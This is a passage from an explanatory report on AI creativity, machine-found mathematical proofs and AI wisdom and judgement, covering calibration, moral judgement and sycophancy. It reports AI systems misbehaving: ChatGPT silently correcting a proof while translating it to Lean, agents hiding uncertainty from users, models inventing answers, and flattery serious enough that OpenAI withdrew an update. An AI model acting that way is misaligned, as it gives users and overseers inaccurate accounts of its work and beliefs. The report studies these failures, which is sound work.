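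The researchers next tested whether the favourite ideas came from the tuning examples. They tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a base model that had only been pretrained, on about 1,000 examples that showed how to lay out a metaphor but included no metaphors about time and no rivers. The tuned model still usually compared time to a river. When the researchers added a single example calling time a sandwich, the model kept writing about rivers. It took five to seven copies of an odd metaphor before the model started using it.

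The base models behaved differently depending on how the text began. Llama compared time to a variety of things, including rubber bands and worms, when given only "Here is a metaphor about time". When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before that text, the answers became much less varied. The table shows the most common comparison for each topic with that opening, and its share of the answers.

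| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% |
| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% |
| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% |

Three organisations trained these models separately, but the models from all three have the same favourite on doubt and language. Fortier and colleagues conclude that models learn the preference in pretraining and that later training only reveals or strengthens it. This is a well-supported guess, because they did not examine the pretraining text and the tuning experiments used one small model and one kind of task.

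They also suspect that changes after pretraining won't be enough to fix the problem, but their own results leave room for more optimism. The base model could write about worms and rubber bands, but stopped doing so when the text began to sound like an obliging assistant. It was capable of variety that the usual prompts don't bring out. That would also explain why Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied metaphors just by telling models to write as a poet known for startling images. With their strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent of the answers they could classify. However, the effective number of ideas did not rise significantly, and nobody checked whether the metaphors were good.

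Carichon and colleagues found something similar with design problems. They tried 25 prompts on five models, and adapted many of the prompts from methods that help human designers get away from obvious solutions. Simple prompts made the ideas more original, but the different models still produced similar ideas.

### How much of premise 2 survives

Premise 2 is false if it means that machines have made almost no progress in creativity. Programs of the 1960s could not have written a story that readers rated as highly as a hobbyist's. It is fair to object that the tests of creativity are poor, and the random word generator shows this for one of them. But human ratings of stories don't have that defect, and in those ratings machines do no worse than amateurs.

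There is a better case that creativity has lagged. GPT-4 was already doing well on word tests in 2023, and there is little sign that creativity has since improved as steeply as mathematics and programming. Because the scoring is so unreliable, it is hard to tell whether progress has really plateaued or the tests are failing to measure it. The experts' reaction to models trained on particular authors suggests that part of the lag comes from what companies choose to train for.

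The narrowness of a model's ideas across many answers is a weakness, but it matters less to the definition of AGI than it seems, because the definition compares a single system with a person, and one person's ideas are narrow too. If a publisher replaced a thousand authors with a single model, the loss of variety could be serious even if every book were competent. That is a good reason to keep the authors, but it isn't evidence that the model lacks an ability each of them has.

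The objection is strongest for exceptional creativity. The best people still outscore models on the word tests, and expert readers preferred the work of trained writers to that of models without special training. The word tests also barely measure Boden's third kind of creativity, which changes the rules of a field, since finding a new use for a brick doesn't change any rules. Such changes are easier to recognise in mathematics and science, where other experts can check whether a new idea works.

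## Original results in mathematics and science

Mathematicians can check whether a new idea works by proving something with it, so they have less room to disagree than people who judge stories. This makes mathematics one of the easiest places to find out whether AI systems can produce ideas that are both new and valuable.

Creating a concept, choosing a problem and solving a problem are separate achievements in mathematics, and they don't all take the same ability. Bernhard Riemann did the first two in his 1859 work on prime numbers. He extended the zeta function, a formula that Leonhard Euler had studied for ordinary numbers, to complex numbers, which can be plotted as points on a plane. This gave mathematicians a new way to think about primes. Riemann also guessed that the function's zeros, the inputs for which it equals zero, all lie on one vertical line, apart from an easily found series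 at −2, −4, −6 and so on. He couldn't prove it, and neither could anyone else for 167 years. Most of the evidence about AI concerns solving problems, rather than choosing them or creating concepts.

### How a machine searches for something new

In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described an early system of this kind, called FunSearch. They tried it on a puzzle related to the card game Set. Each card has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three possible values. Three cards form a "set" if, on every feature, they are all the same or all different. The largest collection with no set in it has 20 cards. Mathematicians want to know how large the collection can be when the cards have more features. FunSearch looks for an answer in a loop:

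1. A language model reads a few of the best programs so far and writes a new one, which decides the order in which to consider the cards.
2. A fixed program adds cards in that order, skips any card that would complete a set, and counts the result.
3. The system discards programs that crash or take too long and stores the others with their scores.
4. It picks some high-scoring programs and returns to step 1.

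With eight features there are 6,561 cards. FunSearch found a collection of 512 cards without a set, and the largest known before had 496. During such a search, the stock of programs that the language model works from gets better, but the model itself doesn't change, unlike in reinforcement learning.

Proofs are harder to search for, because a nearly correct proof is still wrong. Many systems therefore use Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step against basic logical axioms, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Programmers have written several versions of the kernel in different languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. A long proof consists of many smaller results, which Lean can check one by one, so a system can keep the parts that work and retry the rest.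 Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues argue in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* that language models are too unreliable to be of much use in research mathematics, and that having them write formal proofs can get around this problem.

Suppose a model finds a valid proof, on average, once in 10,000 attempts. After 10,000 attempts, it has a 63 per cent chance of having found at least one. A computer running Lean can discard the invalid proofs, which would be impractical for a mathematician to do by hand. This also changes the implications of Yue and colleagues' finding that models can, given hundreds of attempts, solve many problems they usually fail on the first, because one correct answer is enough when answers are easy to check.

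### Known answers and open questions

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of unpublished problems written by mathematicians, with answers that a program can check. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest level, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI's correction dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. But the errors can't explain most of the rise, since a model that solved every sound problem would still have scored far above 5 per cent in 2025.

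In 2021 Ngo suggested that mathematics might be easy for AI, as chess and Go had been, and this result supports that suggestion. However, the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers.

Another of Epoch AI's collections contains 68 of the open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Astra, which could solve practically all of FrontierMath, solved 2 of them (3 per cent) in a run with a fixed budget and reportedly 5 (7 per cent) over all attempts. Part of the difference comes from selection, because a problem stays on such a list only while nobody can solve it. Still, a model with near-perfect scores on problems with known answers can't necessarily solve most open ones.

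Some claims that AI has solved open problems have also been false. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that he marks a problem "open" when he personally doesn't know a solution.

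OpenAI gave more evidence for its later claims. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* presented attempts at ten research-level problems, and the company acknowledged that only experts could properly judge them. By August it was publishing Lean proofs. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* included solutions to two Erdős problems, and OpenAI said the mathematical arguments were the model's own. It put the cost at less than $2,000 per problem but, as Simon Willison (2026) noted on his blog, didn't say how many problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

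### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. The question is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to the problem. The proof describes a vortex that tightens and spins faster and faster while its total energy stays finite. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, OpenAI first set about 100 AI agents to work on the Euler equations, a related system, and they reached a result in about 50 hours. It then gave Navier–Stokes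 to about 10,000 agents, which exchanged 2.7 million messages and found a proof in 88 hours. If all of them worked throughout, their combined working time was about a century. Another model spent 17 hours turning the proof into Lean code.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the solution by far the most important proof yet from an AI model, if it held up. Three days after the announcement, the Clay institute said the problem had "apparently been settled", although its own review will take years. The vortex in the proof depends on an outside force that pushes the fluid. Clay's rules allow such a force, but the proof leaves open what happens without one, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* notes.

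Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that OpenAI's Lean code does not match its written proof. They illustrate the danger with a school-level proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². When they asked ChatGPT to translate it into Lean, ChatGPT used the right factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without mentioning the change, and the code passed. The Lean proof was valid, but the original argument was still wrong.

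One estimate in the Navier–Stokes paper requires control of four extra derivatives (rates of change), while the nearest Lean version requires five and has a different proof. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, but that experts still have to review the paper like any other. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. The difference between the paper and the code has little bearing on whether AI solved the problem, but it matters to anyone who wants to learn from the solution.

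Credit is also in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on related equations with the help of AI. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had drawn on their unpublished drafts, some of which they had kept in an OpenAI coding tool. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen them. Outsiders can't settle this, so they can't be sure how much of the approach the AI came up with itself.

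### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that the model tried about 4,000 problems and that OpenAI published the results it considered significant. If each group answers one problem, the success rate is about 9 per cent, but the true rate could be higher because OpenAI may have left out minor successes. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants the company to publish the failures too.

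About 42 per cent of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The title gives 719 because OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Sutherland told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he thought some of the proofs without Lean code would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

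The manuscripts are slow to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

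In one of the most striking manuscripts, OpenAI claimed that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that the result would have been "an instant Fields Medal" for a human. The Fields Medal is one of the highest honours in mathematics. Six weeks later Alpöge published a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which states that all the nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2. This implies OpenAI's weaker claim, so the claim is true whether or not OpenAI's own proof is sound.

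Alpöge found his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean code. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers accepted every step.

By late November, the main claims stood as follows.

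| Result | Machine check | What outsiders have confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI, September) | Complete | The Clay institute says the problem has "apparently been settled"; the written proof needs separate review |
| 722 manuscripts (OpenAI, October) | About 42 per cent of main results | Individual papers only; OpenAI has withdrawn three |
| Yang–Mills theory exists (OpenAI, October) | Complete | Five physicists agree that the code addresses the right problem |
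| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge with Claude, November) | Complete | Lean specialists certify both statement and proof |
| Navier–Stokes without an outside force (Buckmaster and Alpöge, November) | Not possible until they release a data file | Nothing yet |

The result covers only half of another Millennium problem, which concerns Yang–Mills theory, the basis of much of particle physics. It shows that the theory is mathematically sound, but the other half, the "mass gap", remains open.

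### Where no program can check the work

Outside mathematics, people have found it harder to agree on what AI has achieved. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new system of enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions), according to Reuters's *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. A research group in Copenhagen replied, in The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Both accounts could be true, because "helped discover" covers anything from a decisive insight to some useful analysis. Testing what the enzyme does in a laboratory wouldn't show who first realised that it was worth studying.

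AI research offers a cleaner test, since an agent can run its own experiments on a computer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who wrote the original papers judged the results and rejected both. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

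Two cases are a very small sample, and people who have already answered a question in their own way may be hard to please. But this failure resembles one METR found in code, where changes passed their tests but maintainers wouldn't accept them. The agents could get experiments to run but were apparently worse at judging which ones would answer the question, a skill that no program can score.

### Choosing problems

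People chose most of the famous problems that AI has solved. OpenAI turned to the Millennium problems after it heard a rumour that Anthropic's side had solved one. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, steering the work towards a simpler problem he already understood. He said Claude then "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

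Several mathematicians told Scientific American that they suspected the model had posed some of the problems in the 722 manuscripts itself. Some questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI did not reply when the magazine asked. If the mathematicians are right, AI can already find new questions, though that is easier than finding good ones. Buzzard found seven out of 30 manuscripts relevant, but this doesn't necessarily show that the model has poor taste, because nobody knows how many of 30 randomly chosen human papers he would have found relevant.

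Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang tested the choice of problems more directly in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025). In an earlier study, expert reviewers had rated a language model's research proposals as more novel than those of human experts. All the proposals were about how to use language models better. Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each a human or machine proposal to carry out. Each spent more than 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea had come from.

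Scores for the model's ideas fell much more than scores for the human ideas, on novelty and excitement as well as on how well the ideas worked. The model lost its early advantage, and the human ideas finished slightly ahead on several measures. Reviewers had evidently been impressed by proposals whose weaknesses showed only when someone tried them. The proposals came from a 2024 model, so the study is weak evidence of how well today's models choose ideas. But it does show that ratings of untested ideas are poor evidence of creativity, which is also a reason to be cautious about raters' judgments of new uses for a brick.

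### Creating concepts

There is even less evidence that AI can produce new concepts. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, called the proof a very important milestone, but thought that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. On that view, the AI did an enormous amount of skilled work within a framework that a person had invented. Witten guessed that a proof of the mass gap, for which nobody has developed such a framework, is still "pretty far off".

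The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a better candidate. The Lean and Mathlib communities expect it to contain new ideas, but nobody has explained them yet. Alpöge said that he was not an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". He also expects most of the argument to turn out to be unnecessary once someone finds a simpler proof. The simpler proof might reveal a concept as fruitful as Riemann's own, or just a long and clever calculation.

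Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but not whether a concept is valuable. A concept is valuable if it helps other people understand or prove more, and that takes years to find out. Most of the candidates in November 2026 were less than three months old, so the lack of a clear example of a valuable machine-made concept at that point is weak evidence that machines can't create one.

### Creativity or search?

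These results can be read as showing that AI is already creative. They are new, some are very valuable, and many surprised experts. Michael Douglas, a mathematician at Harvard, said that the release of the 722 manuscripts began a new era for mathematics. If a person had produced the same proofs, nobody would have asked whether that person was creative.

On the other reading, easy checking has turned a creative activity into a search. The number theorist Frank Calegari defended Alpöge with the mathematician Daniel Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book. In Calegari's view, Alpöge had taken the volume with the proof off the shelf, without claiming to have written it in the usual sense.

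The library analogy is useful for thinking about credit, but it misrepresents how the proofs were found. With an alphabet of 30 symbols, there are about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ texts of 1,000 characters, and no computer could search even a tiny fraction of them. A program that picked symbols at random would never reach the Riemann hypothesis, although one that picks nouns at random does very well on the Divergent Association Task. The checker can only accept or reject what the model proposes, so the model's ideas have to be good enough for the search to end. Human mathematicians also try many ideas that fail before one works.

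The share of the credit that belongs to the search depends partly on its size. The Navier–Stokes effort was huge. But OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly all of the 722 manuscripts came from one prompt to one agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. If that is true, "brute force" is a poor description of most of the results. Sutherland advises treating the claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work.

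These proofs undermine the objection's distinction between checkable tasks, where AI does well, and creative ones, where it supposedly doesn't, because proving the Riemann hypothesis is both checkable and creative. It is more reasonable for an objector to narrow premise 2 to creative work whose quality is hard to check than to say that the proof needed no creativity, since the best mathematicians in the world had failed to find one for 167 years.

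That version is much harder to refute, and it covers most of science as well as the arts. A biologist can test a proposed enzyme, but one test may take days of laboratory work, so a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts is of little use unless a quicker check can rule out most of the failures. A person with good judgement does this before starting laboratory work, by dropping most ideas as not worth testing.

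## Wisdom and judgement

Dropping an idea before anyone has tested it takes judgement, and so do most decisions about families, jobs and health. People who make such decisions well are often called wise. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI has become increasingly smart but that its wisdom "has not kept pace", which is close to premise 2. The team of psychologists and computer scientists includes Melanie Mitchell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks. Their paper is an opinion article in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, so it reviews other people's experiments and reports no new ones.

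### Theories of wisdom

Psychologists have several theories of wisdom. The Berlin Wisdom Model treats it as expertise in important and difficult matters of life. This expertise combines knowledge of human nature with an awareness of context, uncertainty and differences in what people value. In Robert Sternberg's balance theory, wise people use their abilities for the common good, and balance their own interests against those of others and of society. The MORE Life Experience Model concerns the psychological resources, such as openness to reflection, that help people cope with life's challenges. Monika Ardelt's questionnaire divides wisdom into cognitive, reflective and affective (roughly, compassionate) parts, according to the Center for Practical Wisdom's *Exploring artificial intelligence as a tool for enhancing wisdom*.

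Johnson and colleagues find a common core in these theories, which they call perspectival metacognition. Metacognition means monitoring and steering one's own thinking. In the perspectival kind, a person coordinates several points of view, including their own, when none of them is simply right. Most people manage this some of the time, for example when they plan ahead, and are foolish at other times. This supports premise 3, which is easiest to defend when it refers to ordinary competence.

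Most of the theories also require concern for other people. A consultant who foresees every consequence of a deal and uses that knowledge to cheat his clients is shrewd but not wise.

### Problems that resist analysis

Johnson and colleagues define wisdom as the ability to deal with intractable problems, which analysis alone can't solve. Textbook problems have correct answers and come with the information needed to find them, but many real problems are intractable. The table lists what makes a problem intractable, according to the article. Willa, Ron and Daphne come from the article, and the other examples are this report's own.

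| Why analysis fails | Example |
|---|---|
| Incommensurable values: the things that matter have no common scale | Willa's children are quarrelling about money, and she has to weigh it against their relationship |
| Transformative outcomes: the result would change what the person wants | Someone is deciding whether to have a child |
| Radical uncertainty: nobody can list the possible outcomes | Ron, a political consultant, is planning a campaign |
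| Chaos: tiny differences at the start lead to very different results | A farmer is planning around the weather three months ahead |
| Changing conditions: the process itself keeps changing | A student is choosing a profession that may soon work differently |
| Unfamiliarity: the case is far outside past experience | Daphne, a cardiologist, sees symptoms she doesn't understand |
| Computational explosion: finding the best answer would take too long | A chess player is choosing a move |

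Machines have been good at chess for decades, so a problem can be intractable in this sense without being hard for AI. Deep Blue couldn't calculate the best move in most positions, but it could search for a good one, and the rules specified what counted as winning. In most of the other examples, it isn't clear what would count as success.

### Strategies and the choice between them

Johnson and colleagues describe wisdom as working in two layers. Object-level strategies suggest a solution to a problem, and metacognitive strategies manage the object-level ones.

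Suppose Willa's son lent his sister £6,000 three years ago and she has repaid none of it. Willa could use three object-level strategies:

- A heuristic, or rule of thumb. "Put family relationships first" suggests that her son should drop the matter for now.
- Narrative thinking, which builds a story out of causes and comparisons. Willa remembers an uncle who let a debt go and resented it for 20 years, which suggests settling the matter at once.
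- A decision technology, meaning a formal procedure. Payments of £100 a month would clear the debt in five years.

Their advice conflicts, so Willa has to use metacognition in three ways:

- Seeking inputs. She realises that she doesn't know why her daughter hasn't paid (intellectual humility) and asks both children for their side (perspective seeking).
- Resolving conflicts. She considers whether her uncle's case really resembles this one (context adaptability). If her daughter has just lost her job, neither the comparison nor the repayment plan fits well.
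- Monitoring outcomes. She checks that the advice makes sense. In the article, Willa would question her usual advice if one child were taking advantage of the other.

Good rules are therefore not enough. "Put family first" is sound advice in most quarrels but bad advice in a case of exploitation, and Willa can't tell from the rule which situation she is in.

Johnson and colleagues think AI is weakest at this second layer. They grant that models have simpler forms of metacognition. Models can sort mathematics problems by the method needed to solve them and, on easier problems, judge whether a step went in the right direction. But in other experiments the article cites, models made up answers instead of admitting ignorance, and misjudged their own abilities and the strength of their evidence.

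Most of these experiments date from 2024 and 2025 and are evidence of weaknesses at one time. "Has not kept pace" is a claim about change, and testing it would require giving successive generations of models the same test. Johnson and colleagues also acknowledge that existing tests of metacognition have focused on confidence, which is only a small part of what they mean by wisdom.

### Confidence and its calibration

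A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate. If it gives ten answers, each at 90 per cent confidence, and only six are right, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. It would have been perfectly calibrated if it had given the same ten answers at 60 per cent confidence.

But a model that attached 60 per cent to everything would give users no hint about which four answers to distrust. A useful model also has to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. The Brier score reflects both qualities:

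Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated confidence, and *o* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. If a model gives ten answers with 90 per cent confidence in each, and six are right, it scores (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10, or 0.33. With 60 per cent confidence in each, it would score 0.24. If it gave 90 per cent to the six right answers and 10 per cent to the four wrong ones, it would score 0.01.

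Knowing when to reject every available answer is a related skill. *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) compared people and models on multiple-choice questions about images. The models were worse than people at rejecting false options. When all the listed answers were wrong, people chose "none of the above" 67.5 per cent of the time, and the best model 52.5 per cent. The strongest models were better at recognising things, scoring up to 81.4 per cent when one of the listed answers was right, against 68.1 for people. Only five people took part, and not every model showed the weakness. On a harder set of questions where "none of the above" was always right, 20 open-source models averaged 24.3 per cent, but one of them, GLM-4.1V-Thinking, scored 60.8, almost the same as people's 62.0.

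### Doubts that never reach the user

Even if a model notices a problem, that doesn't help a user who never hears about it. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, studied this in AI agents, which are models that can search the web and run programs over many steps. In some runs, the researchers gave an agent two passages that contradicted each other. In others, they chose research questions on which the model had started out confidently wrong, so its searches might turn up evidence against its own belief. A language model then read the record of each run and judged three things:

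- whether the agent identified the conflict;
- whether it then tried to resolve it, for example with a new search;
- whether it warned the user, when its final answer was wrong, that the answer was uncertain.

Some agents identified conflicts without warning about them. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, scored 90 per cent on a measure of identifying conflicts that penalises both misses and false alarms, for one set of questions, but its wrong answers often carried no warning. Agents tended to warn less on the question sets where they were more accurate. In the researchers' fitted curve, the warning rate fell from about 38 per cent at low accuracy to under 10 per cent at high accuracy.

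Sun and colleagues then told the agents, in a short clause added to their instructions, to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts. The table shows how often the agents gave a warning with their wrong answers on MoNaCo, a set of questions that take many steps of research.

| Agent | Usual instructions (per cent) | With the added clause (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 1.6 | 60.7 |
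| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.9 | 60.8 |
| Qwen-Agent with Qwen3.5-9B | 16.7 | 44.9 |

The agents could evidently express doubt when asked to. But the measure covers only wrong answers, so an agent that hedged about everything would score 100 per cent. GPT-5's accuracy also fell, from 30.1 to 23.2 per cent. The study has no human scores, so it can't show whether people would have been more forthcoming about their doubts.

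Sun and colleagues suspect that ordinary scoring trains models not to express uncertainty. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing. If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 50 per cent. If this explanation is right, overconfidence results partly from scoring that developers could change.

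### Social and moral judgement

Models often do better than people on tests of social judgement that have an answer key. Researchers in Geneva and Bern gave six models five standard tests of emotional intelligence. The models averaged 82 per cent and people 56, according to the University of Geneva's *Could AI understand emotions better than we do?*. In one question, a colleague has stolen Michael's idea and is getting the credit. Michael can argue with the colleague, talk to his superior, resent the colleague in silence, or steal an idea back. According to the key, the correct answer was to talk to his superior. PsyPost's *AI chatbots outperform humans in evaluating social situations, study finds* describes another study, in which five chatbots and 276 pilot applicants picked the best and worst of four responses to each of 12 situations. The chatbots did better than the applicants when scored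 against a key supplied by 109 experts.

These tests leave out much of what Willa had to do. They supply the options, so the test-taker doesn't have to think of any, and they describe Michael's problem in a couple of sentences. If his superior is the colleague's best friend, the recommended answer may be a mistake. A wise adviser would ask about their relationship, but a multiple-choice test gives no credit for asking.

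*PERSO* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026) tested models and people on real arguments from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Shown two replies to the same post, the best of three people picked the one that had changed the poster's mind 15 times out of 20, and the best model did slightly better. The best person was better at predicting what the poster would believe, feel and intend after reading a reply. Three people are too few for a firm comparison. The successful replies were also longer on average (242 words against 155), so a preference for longer replies would have helped in picking them.

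Researchers have often tested whether models agree with people on moral questions. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study in which two OpenAI models predicted how people would rate 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. Their predictions correlated highly with the average ratings of 940 people but clearly differed from them in 52 of the 60 situations. Both can be true because correlation doesn't measure how extreme the ratings are. If people rate three acts 3, 4 and 5 and a model rates them 1, 4 and 7, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the model's ratings are much more extreme. The OpenAI models tended to rate good acts too high and bad acts too low.

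One model used only nine different scores and the other 16, while the human ratings had 57 different values. This comparison overstates the difference, because the human ratings were averages over hundreds of people, which can take almost any value. One person would probably use only a few scores too. The models, GPT-4o from 2024 and text-davinci-003 from 2022, were also old.

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) is harder to dismiss. Models rated a set of moral scenarios almost exactly as people did. When the researchers reworded the scenarios, people's ratings changed so much that the new ones correlated only 0.54 with the old, while the models' ratings changed much less. Perhaps the models responded to the overall impression of a scenario and missed a detail that mattered to people.

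Models don't automatically agree more with people on moral questions as they get better at other things. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compared models with people on dilemmas about whom a driverless car should spare. The closest version of GPT-4 was a distance of 0.6 from human judgements, while most of the newer GPT-4o and o1 models were 0.9 to 1.0 away. But a model that disagrees with the average person isn't necessarily wrong.

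Training on problems with right answers may even make models less cooperative. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested models on economic games, including the public goods game. In a typical version, four players start with 100 points each and choose how much to put into a common pot, which is doubled and shared equally. If everyone puts in everything, each ends with 200 points. But players get back only half of each point they contribute, so each player earns more by keeping everything. Reasoning models cooperated less than other models and did less to enforce norms.

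This goes further than premise 4 because it suggests that some training on checkable tasks makes broad skills worse. However, the comparison used off-the-shelf models, which may differ in more than their reasoning training. A separate study by Helmholtz Munich and two partner institutions found that GPT-4, which is not a reasoning model, was also good at games where it pursued its own interests and weak at those that required coordination.

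### Advice compared with an ethicist's

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' letters in The Ethicist, a New York Times column. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared his advice on 50 dilemmas with GPT-4o's. The 900 raters judged the model's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct (The Decoder, *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*). Their ratings of the two for nuance did not differ significantly.

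Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people should take such results with a grain of salt because the column's questions are so difficult. The model's writing style may also explain them. In an earlier study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults preferred GPT-4's moral explanations to those of undergraduates, without knowing which were which. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to the way the model writes. That is plausible for a comparison with undergraduates, but less convincing for the later result, because Appiah is an accomplished writer.

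The more serious limitation is that nobody followed the advice, so raters could judge only how it read, not how it turned out for the people who had written in. Si and colleagues' reviewers were impressed by machine-written research proposals but were less impressed once someone had carried them out, and the same may happen with advice.

### Sycophancy

A model can also please its readers through sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or go along with what they believe at the expense of accuracy. Sycophancy likely results from training on human preferences, because people often like to hear that they are right. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found it in assistants from several companies and found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update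 to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much.

A model needs to change its answer when a user gives a good reason, but not merely because the user objects. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and a user objects to every answer without giving a reason. If the model always gives way, it abandons 80 right answers. Training it never to give way would protect those answers, but it would also keep the 20 wrong ones and ignore the next user, who may have a good reason to object.

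This makes humility hard to measure from a single reply. Sun and colleagues point out that hedging in an open-ended answer could be either humility or sycophancy. They avoided the problem by using questions with known answers, but Willa's son can't check the answer to his question that way.

### Sounding wise and acting wisely

Language models learn from a great deal of text about wise people, so they can give wise-sounding answers whether or not they would act on them. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026), models and human experts assessed people with neurodevelopmental disorders for disability benefits and rated their own intellectual humility on a questionnaire. The models averaged 41.4 points and the experts 29.0. But in both groups, those with higher scores did not make decisions that matched their own assessments any better, so the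 questionnaire is a poor guide to the judgement of either.

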